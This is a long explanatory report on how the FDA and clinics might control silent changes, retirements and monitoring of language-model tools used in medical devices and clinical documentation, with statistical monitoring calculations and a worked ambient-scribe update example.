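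OpenAI is also closing several services around its models. It set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and made its evaluation dashboard read-only on the same schedule. Both could be part of a manufacturer's testing records. From January 6, 2027, customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-service platform. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. A manufacturer could therefore have an authorized plan to fine-tune its tool on new data but become unable to carry it out.

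### What the manufacturer can do

Pinning takes little effort and should be the minimum for any device, though the manufacturer then forgoes improvements, including better resistance to jailbreaks, until it has tested them. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers who need a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but customers can't currently use them.

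Besides naming the model, a contract with the supplier can cover how changes are handled. Hall Render recommends that companies review their terms on versioning, update notifications, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. For a device, the most valuable term would probably be advance notice of changes to filters and hosting, with access to the changed service before patients use it. A large manufacturer may be able to negotiate this, but a start-up that pays a few thousand dollars a month probably has to accept the standard terms. No supplier is likely to promise notice before an urgent security fix.

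A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, can keep the file and use the same version for as long as it wants. It can also control the hardware, which affected a small share of verdicts when Suzuki changed it. But the manufacturer has to buy or rent the processors, secure them, keep the service running around the clock and build its own filters. The model may also be less capable than the best commercial ones. Renting the open model from a cloud host avoids much of that work but subjects the manufacturer to the host's retirement schedule, though it can move the same weights to another host.

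A manufacturer can qualify a second model to switch to if the first one disappears or changes. It tests the whole tool with both models, ideally from different suppliers, and includes both in its submission. This is expensive to maintain. If each version lasts 16 months, the manufacturer has to qualify a replacement every eight months on average instead of every 16, and each model will probably need its own prompt. The second model also has to be good enough to use in treating patients, which may be a hard standard for a backup to meet. The expense still seems worthwhile for a tool that patients rely on daily, but less so for one that drafts summaries a physician could write without it.

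To detect a silent change, which none of these measures reveals, the manufacturer can send the live service the same questions on a fixed schedule and compare the answers with a reference set. In October 2024, Innolitics published a proposal to the FDA for such a test, run nightly, and asked whether it would be enough to catch a cloud provider changing a model unexpectedly. The FDA has now asked the whole industry about the broader problem.

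Because the answers vary anyway, the manufacturer has to decide how much variation should set off an alarm. Suppose it sends 200 questions every night, and each answer normally has a 5% chance of differing from the reference in a way that matters. That gives about 10 differences on an ordinary night. If the alarm goes off at 20 or more, and the answers vary independently, there will be about one false alarm a year. A silent change that raises the rate to 15% has a more than 98% chance of setting off the alarm on the first night. A change that raises the rate to 7% has about a 7% chance of setting it off each night, so detection will take about two weeks on average. A new filter that affects only questions about overdoses may never set off the alarm unless the 200 questions include several on that subject.

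A test that detects when the supplier has changed the model takes few resources to run, but patients use the changed model until the test detects the change. The manufacturer also can't learn from the test what changed or whether the new answers are worse. If the manufacturer has no second model to switch to, its only immediate choices are to suspend the tool or leave it running while it investigates.

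### Where the quality rules fall short

The device rules already cover parts that a manufacturer buys from someone else. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical-device quality systems. Under that standard, a manufacturer must evaluate its suppliers in proportion to the risk and check that purchased products meet its requirements. Where applicable, it must also get a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a change that affects whether the product meets those requirements.

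IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) that fits language models fairly well. It includes generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device. The manufacturer must identify each SOUP item and its version, specify what the item must do, and have a procedure for evaluating upgrades, fixes and obsolescence. If the software could cause injury, the manufacturer must also review the supplier's published list of known faults.

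A device manufacturer that uses a database program can install version 12.3, read its list of bugs and decide when to install 12.4. A rented language model runs on the supplier's computers, so the manufacturer has no copy to keep. The model also has no real equivalent of a bug list, because a tendency to understate the urgency of chest pain, for example, isn't a fault that an engineer can find in the code and add to a numbered list.

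The rules also work only if someone notices the change. An unannounced change doesn't appear in the manufacturer's design records, so it never triggers the repeat verification that Lenz says a design change requires. The regulation doesn't require the supplier to report the change, because it generally applies to makers of finished devices and not to makers of components. The manufacturer therefore has a notice agreement only if the supplier is willing to sign one.

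### The Foundation Model Device Master File

The FDA's discussion paper suggests a way for suppliers to give information to the agency without giving it to their customers. A supplier could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File, which the FDA would keep confidential. With the supplier's permission, a manufacturer that built a device on the model could refer to the file in its marketing submission, and FDA reviewers would read the two together.

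According to Hall Render and Innolitics, the file could contain:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails in health care
- results on medical benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available

The FDA already runs a master file program for devices. Innolitics reports that in 2024 the FDA suggested using it for a foundation model, in the minutes of a meeting about a planned submission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to a practice in drug review. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy its capsules, but the FDA needs to know the ingredients to assess the drugs that come in them.

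Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any device use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. That requirement makes sense because the same model can be safe in a tool that records glucose readings and dangerous in one that diagnoses strokes. If 20 manufacturers used the same model, the file would save duplicated work and might lead reviewers to treat them more consistently.

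A confidential file would help the manufacturer less than the FDA reviewer. The reviewer could read about the model's known failures in health care, but the manufacturer, which has to design the tests and safeguards, might not be allowed to. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, summarizing the FDA's 2024 position, notes that manufacturers may struggle to ensure quality and safety when they have limited access to information about a third-party model's architecture, training and data. The file wouldn't solve this problem unless the supplier also shared the relevant parts with its customers.

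The capsule comparison has a limit too. A capsule maker sells to drug companies, so it has a commercial reason to help them through review, and its recipe can stay the same for years. A supplier of general-purpose models sells mostly to other kinds of customers and may replace a model within 16 months, and each new version would need a new or amended file.

The FDA acknowledges that suppliers may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks in Question 25 what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier would take on work and some risk of exposing trade secrets, and would get no authorization in return. It might also prefer not to give a regulator a written list of the ways its model fails in medicine. Innolitics thinks helping customers through FDA review could set a supplier apart. This is plausible if manufacturers start choosing models on that basis, or if the FDA asks for less evidence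 when a device's submission refers to a good file. Of the items on the list, the update commitments would help most with silent changes, and they are also the part a supplier could publish without revealing secrets.

### Who should be responsible

Device makers, suppliers and clinicians have all lobbied the FDA. Much of the argument has been about the burden on manufacturers and clinics, and less of it has been about the company that supplies the model.

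AdvaMed and other device industry groups told the FDA in an earlier consultation on AI performance that its existing quality system controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. MDMA, another manufacturers' group, argued that "locked" models, which don't change autonomously, may carry less risk and not need monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reports. Exempting locked models is reasonable for an X-ray program whose manufacturer holds the only copy of the model. But a supplier can change a language model that a manufacturer rents, even if the manufacturer considers it locked, so rented models shouldn't get the same exemption.

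The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers, wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment. CTA, a technology industry trade association, told the agency that few established protocols cover who should monitor generative tools after deployment, or how. It asked for guidance specific to generative AI and favored partnerships between the FDA, developers and health care organizations, but opposed burdensome mandates.

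Hospitals and medical groups have said that monitoring is the manufacturer's job. Vaidya reports that provider groups asked in 2026 for technology companies to be held responsible. That would protect doctors from blame for a model they can't inspect, but "technology companies" could mean the manufacturer, the supplier or both.

The manufacturer is in the best position to test the finished device and should answer for the result. Making the supplier responsible for every device would be unfair, because it doesn't know what prompt the manufacturer wrote or which patients use the tool. It would probably also be counterproductive, because the supplier might respond by banning all medical uses. But only the supplier knows when it has changed a filter or moved a model to different hardware, so it should at least have to report these changes to customers whose products can injure someone.

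The FDA may not need new powers over suppliers to achieve some of this. Before clearing a higher-risk device, it could ask the manufacturer to show that a notice agreement, a pinned version and a tested fallback are in place. Suppliers that wanted the business would then have to offer such terms. Manufacturers would have fewer models to choose from, especially small manufacturers, which have the least bargaining power.

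## Monitoring a cleared tool in use

A cleared tool can get worse even if its model is pinned and its supplier reports every change. New patients arrive with different problems, and medical knowledge changes. Tests before release also can't cover everything users will type. The manufacturer therefore needs a way to notice problems once patients depend on the tool.

### Three ways to watch a tool

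The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three monitoring methods from the FDA discussion paper. The first is periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer reruns the tests that set the tool's performance baseline and compares the results with preset thresholds. In the second, clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Innolitics adds that these clinicians would be independent. The third is monitoring for drift, which may come from changes in the patients, the surrounding data or parts of the model.

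Each method is good at detecting different problems:

| Problem | Re-benchmarking | Clinician review of a sample | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's new filter blocks questions about overdoses | Detects it if the tests include overdoses | Probably misses it, because such questions are rare | Detects it if the manufacturer counts refusals by topic |
| A guideline changes but the tool's library doesn't | Misses it until someone updates the answer key | Detects it if the reviewers know the new guideline | Misses it, because the tool and its inputs are the same |
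| A clinic starts treating many Spanish speakers | Misses it if all the tests are in English | Detects errors if the reviewers read Spanish | Detects the new mix of languages, but not its effect on accuracy |
| An update drops allergies from 1% of chart summaries | Detects it if the graders check for omissions | Needs a large sample and access to the charts | Probably misses it, because the summaries look normal |

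Re-benchmarking uses the same questions each time, so a lower score probably means that the tool has changed. But a good score only covers the kinds of questions in the test. Drift monitoring takes little work and can run all the time, since software can track message lengths, languages, refusals or referrals to emergency care. However, a rise in referrals may mean either that the tool has become too cautious or that more patients are ill, as in flu season.

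A manufacturer would probably combine automated monitoring with human review. In a 2025 alert about an earlier FDA request for comments, Crowell & Moring gave a hypothetical example that pairs automated drift alerts with periodic review by radiologists. The manufacturer can use the drift alerts to decide when to look, and the radiologists can judge whether anything is wrong.

### How many outputs clinicians must review

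Clinician review is the most direct of the three methods, but it takes many outputs to detect a rise in rare errors. Suppose 0.5% of a tool's outputs contain a harmful error, and the rate doubles to 1% after some change. A manufacturer that reviews 200 outputs would expect to find one harmful error before the change and two after.

Those numbers are too small to show reliably whether the error rate has doubled. If the manufacturer raises an alarm whenever it finds two or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in 26% of reviews when the rate hasn't changed and miss a doubling 40% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, it must wait for four errors, which leaves only a 14% chance of detecting the doubling.

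The required sample size depends on the old rate *p₀*, the new rate *p₁*, and how often the manufacturer will tolerate each kind of mistake. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise), the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With rates of 0.5% and 1%, this gives about 1,600 outputs. The manufacturer would expect 8 harmful errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher number of outputs.

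Even the requirement of 1,600 outputs is optimistic, because the formula treats the old rate as known. If the manufacturer has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 3,700 outputs from before the change and 3,700 from after. If the reviewers notice only half of the harmful errors, the 1,600 rises to about 3,200.

Reading 1,600 outputs at two minutes each takes one clinician about 53 hours, which isn't much for a company selling a medical device. The larger problem is delay, because a manufacturer that reviews 200 outputs a month needs eight months to reach 1,600. If the tool gives 100,000 answers a year, patients and clinicians will have received about 330 additional harmful answers by then.

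Reviews on the scale needed for monitoring have been done. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study a GPT-4o tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

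Penda also tracked a much cheaper measure, the share of visits that ended with a red signal still unresolved. At first this share was similar whether or not clinicians could see the signals. After Penda added coaching and encouragement from colleagues, it fell to about 20% among clinicians who had the tool. This was a good use of drift monitoring because the number was available quickly and Penda acted on it. But the signal comes from the same language model as the advice, so it can't reveal errors that the model fails to detect. The tool also wasn't an FDA-cleared device, and most manufacturers wouldn't keep running a study with outside funding and 108 raters year after year.

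### Using another model to select outputs

According to Innolitics, the FDA asks in Question 20 whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A supervisory model can read every output and pass suspicious ones to a clinician. If the model is reasonably good, this helps a great deal with the sampling problem.

Suppose the supervisor flags 80% of harmful outputs and 2% of acceptable ones. At the old error rate, 2,000 outputs contain 10 harmful errors. The supervisor flags 8 of them, along with about 40 acceptable outputs. If the error rate doubles, it flags 16 harmful outputs and again about 40 acceptable ones. Clinicians who read only the flagged outputs therefore confirm 8 errors before the change and 16 after it. To find as many in a random sample, they would have to read 1,600 outputs instead of about 50.

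This works only while the supervisor keeps catching the same share of errors. An update might introduce a kind of error the supervisor can't detect, such as the omissions that several language-model judges missed in the studies described earlier. The number of confirmed errors would stay level or fall as the tool got worse. A sensible program would use the supervisor to detect familiar errors quickly and keep a smaller random sample to look for new ones.

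### What manufacturers must already do

The FDA's quality rules require device manufacturers to record and evaluate every complaint that a device is deficient. If a manufacturer finds an underlying fault, it must investigate the cause, fix the fault and check that the fix worked.

Manufacturers must also report some problems to the FDA. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

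Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. Physicians' offices are exempt, although many language-model tools are meant for them. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

If the manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA uses the word "recall" for corrections as well as removals, so a software patch for a dangerous dosing error can be a recall even if no one sends a product back. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death.

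It's unclear how the malfunction rule applies to a tool whose outputs vary. The FDA's regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the specification allows harmful errors in 0.5% of outputs, a manufacturer could argue that a single harmful error is within specification and that only a higher rate is a malfunction. The FDA could reply that a tool that tells a patient with chest pain to wait has failed to perform as intended. The second reading seems better for dangerous errors, because under the first a manufacturer would have to report a near miss only if it had statistics showing that such errors had become more common.

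### How well reporting works for AI devices

Reports about AI devices often don't contain enough information to show whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

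People may also be more likely to report visible faults than wrong answers. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues analyzed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, all reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them. A radiographer can see that an image is blurred or missing, but a wrong reading of a clear image may look like a correct one. Only 7% of the events involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

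Recall data are somewhat more encouraging. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorized AI devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. Manufacturers therefore do find and correct some faults fairly quickly. But many of these faults were presumably present when the FDA authorized the device, so the figures also support better testing before sale.

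All three studies are mostly or entirely about conventional AI devices, and reporting will probably work less well for language models. The FDA warns in its discussion paper that hallucinations may appear authentic to users, Eglovitch reports. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the language model in an insulin app records too high a glucose reading and the app raises the dose. The patient wakes up shaking, eats something and assumes that dinner was too small. The patient doesn't complain, so the manufacturer has nothing to evaluate or report.

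Someone has to notice an error, connect it to the tool and take the trouble to report it. Suppose users notice one harmful error in five, trace half of those to the tool, and report a tenth of those they trace. The tool with 100,000 answers a year and a harmful error rate of 0.5% would make 500 harmful errors a year, and the manufacturer would get 5 reports. If the error rate doubled, the manufacturer would get about 10 reports a year and might easily attribute the extra five to having more customers.

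According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) encouraged the agency to update adverse event reporting so that it captures problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and real patients. Better categories would help with reports like the 148 that Handley and colleagues couldn't classify, but the system would still miss errors that nobody reports.

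Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed building mandatory feedback into the interface of AI health tools, Medical Device Network reports. This would make reporting much easier, but busy clinicians might get used to clicking "fine" on everything, and users can't report errors they haven't noticed. It would probably work better to require feedback on a small random share of outputs and specifically ask clinicians to compare each answer with the patient's chart.

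### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterward

The FDA asks in Question 18 whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. Covington thinks the agency may be open to this, although the FDA has not committed to it.

Innolitics is the most forceful advocate of exchanging some premarket testing for monitoring after launch, and proposed something similar at the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of the model in one test population, months before launch. The manufacturer must also pay for the study before it has any revenue, which can bankrupt it. Manufacturers pay for monitoring over the product's life, and monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

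The argument about versions is strong for rented models. In the previous section's GPT-5 timeline, the cleared tool could use the model it was tested with for only 222 days. A two-year trial of that tool would have ended after its model shut down. If the FDA insists on a large study of a product that will soon be replaced, it may get very good evidence about a version that clinics no longer use.

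Innolitics, which sells this kind of monitoring, also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. This somewhat undermines its case, because if that is true, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in return for monitoring that would have happened without the exchange. The FDA would gain only if the exchange made the monitoring stricter or gave the agency access to the results.

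The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the manufacturer collects the evidence. People in a trial have agreed to take part, and someone monitors them for harm. A patient who uses a cleared app may reasonably assume that testing is over.

Monitoring can also replace a premarket test, but slowly. As calculated earlier, 3,000 emergency cases without a failure make a failure rate above 0.1% implausible. Suppose the FDA let a manufacturer skip the premarket test and rely on monitoring. If the tool has 100,000 conversations a year and 1% of them are emergencies, the manufacturer would need three years to see 3,000 emergencies, and any failures in that time would affect real people. It would probably change the model at least once in those years, and would then have to restart the count.

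It's also unclear how the FDA would enforce its side of the bargain once a tool is on sale, when clinics depend on it and the manufacturer needs the income. The FDA can order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices under section 522 of the Act, but normally for no more than 36 months unless the manufacturer agrees to longer. It can also make surveillance one of the controls for a new type of device that comes through De Novo. A broad bargain might need the new legislation that Lenz mentions.

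Lenz points to an earlier FDA guidance document on weighing benefits and risks in premarket approval and De Novo reviews. It indicated that the agency might authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data were collected after sale. In Lenz's experience, however, the FDA's device center has been reluctant to do this. If the center does so for generative AI, makers of other devices may ask for the same treatment.

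The agency also ran a Software Precertification pilot with nine companies to test whether it could review a trusted company's products more lightly before sale and rely more on real-world data. It concluded in 2022 that it would need new legislation to do this.

Studies required after approval can also take a long time. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that the FDA had ordered 313 studies as conditions of approval since 2007, of which 20% were complete and 72% were still running. Some had started only recently, so the low completion rate doesn't mean companies were ignoring their obligations. But a language model may be obsolete before such a study finishes.

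Under TEMPO, the FDA pilot that lets Limbic sell its voice therapist without premarket authorization, companies collect real-world data on their products, MedTech Dive reports. The pilot will be a more useful test of monitoring than another round of comments if the FDA publishes how many problems the companies found, how long they took to find them and what they did next. No such results appear to be public yet.

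Some comments on the discussion paper support stronger monitoring without a reduction in premarket evidence. Struck (2026), in *Coalition for Health AI Urges FDA to Keep Rigorous Premarket Review*, reports that the coalition, whose members include health systems and technology companies, wants the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterward. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to take account of a device's controls after sale, which is closer to accepting monitoring in place of some premarket evidence, though it also wants evidence of performance.

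Relying on monitoring instead of a study looks reasonable for a tool whose errors are frequent enough to measure, quick to show up and easy to reverse, such as one that drafts visit summaries for a physician to correct. It looks much worse for a tool that decides whether chest pain is an emergency, because its worst errors are rare and can be fatal. The FDA could at least require the manufacturer to calculate how long monitoring would take to detect a problem the study would have ruled out, and how many patients would be affected in the meantime. The manufacturer should do the study if detection would take three years.

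The FDA could introduce the exchange in the terms of a single authorization, without waiting for a new policy. Covington notes that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, but that the FDA authorized its first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress or any guidance had formalized them.

### Deciding when to roll back

The manufacturer normally decides whether to roll back a tool to an earlier version, and it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing decision. It should therefore set the triggers for a rollback in advance, as it does with acceptance criteria for an update.

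The manufacturer's response should depend on the signal. If a tool tells someone with symptoms of a stroke to book an appointment, the manufacturer should suspend that function the same day, without waiting for 1,600 reviews. After a statistically significant rise in less serious errors, the manufacturer might hold an update back from more clinics until it understands the cause. A drift alert alone is usually a reason to read some outputs, not to withdraw a product that patients rely on.

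The FDA also asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. A manufacturer can see errors across many clinics, but it may never learn that a patient went to hospital two days after getting reassuring advice from its tool. The hospital knows about the patient but can't tell whether other hospitals have had the same problem. They need an agreement to share this information, and it should name someone at the clinic who can switch the tool off without the manufacturer's permission.

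The device rules set deadlines for reporting a correction but no general deadline for rolling a tool back to an earlier version. A manufacturer that hosts its tool in the cloud could roll it back in minutes. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) for a change that only returns the device to its most recently cleared specifications.

However, a manufacturer can roll back only while the earlier version still exists. Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The manufacturer spends 30 days testing the successor and then switches, which leaves 30 days in which it can roll back. At 200 reviews a month, it will have reviewed only 200 outputs before the old model is retired, far too few to detect a doubling of harmful errors. To review 1,600 in time, it would need to read about 53 a day, which would take just under two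 hours daily. That is manageable only if clinicians are ready to start on the day of the switch.

The manufacturer can also release the new version to a fraction of users first. This limits how many patients are exposed and lets the manufacturer compare both versions in the same month, instead of comparing January's patients with June's. However, a smaller group takes longer to produce enough outputs, so the manufacturer has to start well before the old model's retirement date.

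If the old version is no longer available, the manufacturer has to switch to a tested fallback, suspend the tool or fix the new version. Even adding one sentence to the system prompt may require a new submission if the change is significant and no change control plan covers it. CTA warned the FDA that rules designed for physical devices can undermine rapid safety updates to generative tools. This concern is reasonable here, because delaying a good fix leaves patients exposed to the fault. But an emergency prompt edit can cause new errors elsewhere, so a change control plan should include a short set of tests for urgent fixes, followed by the full tests within days.

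## How clinics can control updates to tools the FDA has not cleared

The FDA has never reviewed most of the language-model tools that clinics use, usually because the tools do clerical work, qualify for the decision support exemption or aren't offered for a medical purpose. When a vendor changes the model, nobody will test the new version unless the vendor or the clinic chooses to.

### Which tools clinics use

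Note-writing tools, also called ambient scribes, listen to a visit and draft the clinician's note. Other tools summarize a patient's chart or answer questions from the medical literature. Some clinics also buy accounts with a general chatbot for their staff.

About 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their electronic health records in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The share has probably risen a good deal since then. A newer national study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that more hospitals use generative tools than the older predictive tools that calculate risk scores. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive tools. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals with Epic records software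 had adopted a note-writing tool by June 2025. Larger hospitals and those in better financial health were more likely to have done so.

A hospital can adopt a tool without most of its clinicians using it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians on January 15, 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included text from the tool.

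Physicians' own reports show rapid growth. In AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which the American Medical Association ran in January and February, 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey asked about AI in general, but most of the common uses involve generating text:

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
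| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Another 9% of physicians weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and a practice can't control updates very well if its physicians don't know which tools it has.

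### A change control plan for a clinic

A clinic can adapt the FDA's change control plan for its own use. It can often decide when a vendor's change to a model reaches its patients, though it usually can't decide how the vendor changes the model.

1. Keep an inventory. It should list each tool's purpose, vendor, users and model version, and one named person who is responsible for it. A note-writing tool often has two models, one that transcribes speech and one that writes the note, and a change to either can cause errors. If the vendor won't name its models, the clinic can ask for a release number that changes whenever a model or prompt does.
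2. Agree with the vendor on which changes it may make without asking. The contract should state these, along with the notice period for the rest.
3. Hold a local test set. For a note-writing tool, this means recorded visits, including some with interpreters, strong accents, long drug lists and children whose parents do the talking. For a literature assistant, it could be 50 questions with sources that a clinician has already checked. The vendor shouldn't see the test set.
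4. Set pass thresholds before anyone sees the results, with a separate one for each dangerous kind of error.
5. Release the update to a few users first. They should be people who will report problems, and not only enthusiasts.
6. Tell clinicians what changed. "The new version writes shorter notes and sometimes leaves out family history" is more useful than a version number.
7. Keep a way back. The vendor may be able to restore the old version for a few weeks, but not after its own model supplier retires the model. The clinic should therefore also be able to work without the tool.

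For the second step, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Change | May the vendor make it without asking? | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent security fix | Yes, if it gives notice afterward | Checks a few outputs |
| New page layout | Yes, with notice | Checks that nothing is missing |
| New model, prompt or speech recognizer | No; 30 days' notice | Runs the local test |
| New function, such as suggesting diagnoses | No; the function stays off | Decides whether it wants the function, and asks whether it makes the tool a device |
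| Training on the clinic's recordings | No | Makes a separate agreement, or refuses |

General chatbots are harder to control because their suppliers change them for millions of customers at once, and staff may be able to pick a different model from a menu. A clinic can restrict what staff use the chatbot for and, if its account allows, which models they can choose. It should also ask staff about personal accounts. More than three-quarters of physicians in the AMA survey used AI at least weekly outside work, and some presumably use the same accounts for questions about patients.

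After the release, the clinic should record what clinicians correct. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal rules, recommends recording overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorize treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. Without both figures, nobody could tell how often the review changed the result.

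A practice with two or three physicians doesn't need a committee, blinded graders or a staged release. It should still keep a one-page inventory, a contract clause requiring notice of updates, and a way to switch the tool off. For a test set, staff can read out 20 scripted visits, which avoids storing recordings of patients. Even if the tool makes no serious errors in those 20 visits, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 14%, so this test will catch only gross failures, such as a version that leaves out every allergy.

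### A worked example: a note-writing tool gets a new model

An imaginary group practice has 40 clinicians who each see 20 patients a day. The vendor of its note-writing tool gives 30 days' notice that it will switch the tool to a new language model.

The practice first needs some idea of how many errors are normal. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. About 1.47% of the sentences contained something invented, and 44% of these inventions were major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The omission rate, measured against the sentences in the transcripts, was 3.45%, and about 17% of the omissions were major.

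If errors are spread evenly, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one major invention is

1 − (1 − 0.0147 × 0.44)²⁰ ≈ 12%

The same calculation for a visit with 75 sentences of transcript gives about a 35% chance of a major omission. In 150 visits, the practice would expect about 18 notes with a major invention and 53 with a major omission. These rates are averages over 18 experimental set-ups, some much worse than others, so a finished product should do better. The practice can use them to plan the test, but it still has to measure the old version of its own tool.

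The vendor runs both versions of the tool on the practice's 150 recorded visits. Two clinicians compare each pair of notes with the transcript, without knowing which version produced which note. They listen to the recording where the transcript is unclear, and count only errors that could affect care. A language-model judge could help find invented facts, but the clinicians should look for omissions themselves because these judges often miss them.

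| Notes with a serious error | Old version | New version | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 41 | 30 | 5 more than the old version | Pass |
| Invented finding | 13 | 11 | 2 more than the old version | Pass |
| Wrong drug, dose or allergy | 2 | 6 | 1 more than the old version | Fail |

Total errors fall from 56 to 47, so a practice that counted all errors together would accept the update. But drug errors rise from 1.3% to 4% of notes. With 800 visits a day, this would mean about 32 notes with a drug error instead of 11, before clinicians corrected any.

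The difference could be due to chance. The new version made a drug error in five notes that the old version got right, and avoided an error the old version made in one other note. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would happen about 11% of the time. The practice could test more visits to find out, but it's quicker to read the five notes first.

In four of them, the patient said a drug's name unclearly. The old version left a blank for the physician to fill in, but the new version wrote a drug with a similar name, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, instead of hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety. This looks like a real and dangerous change in behavior, because a physician is more likely to notice a blank than a plausible drug name.

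The practice refuses the update and keeps the old version. It describes the problem to the vendor, and the vendor changes the prompt so that the tool checks each drug against the patient's medication list and leaves a blank if there is no match. This fix could cause a new error, since a newly prescribed drug won't be on the list yet. The practice tests the new version on the same 150 visits and 50 new ones, many with new prescriptions. If it passes, four clinicians use it for two weeks, or about 800 visits, before everyone else gets it.

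If the vendor can't keep the old version running, the practice could turn off the medication section of the note or have clinicians write their own notes until the fix is ready. Writing their own notes should not take clinicians much longer. A 2026 study of five academic health systems, announced in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, found only modest time savings from these tools.

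Physicians also catch some errors when they read and sign each note. But the experiments on automation bias suggest they will miss others, especially on a busy day, so the practice shouldn't treat their signature as a substitute for the test.

### Rules and voluntary standards

Federal health-IT rules have given hospitals some help with this work, but most of that help is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. From the start of 2025, certified products that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes" of the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how its developer would maintain it.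 Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

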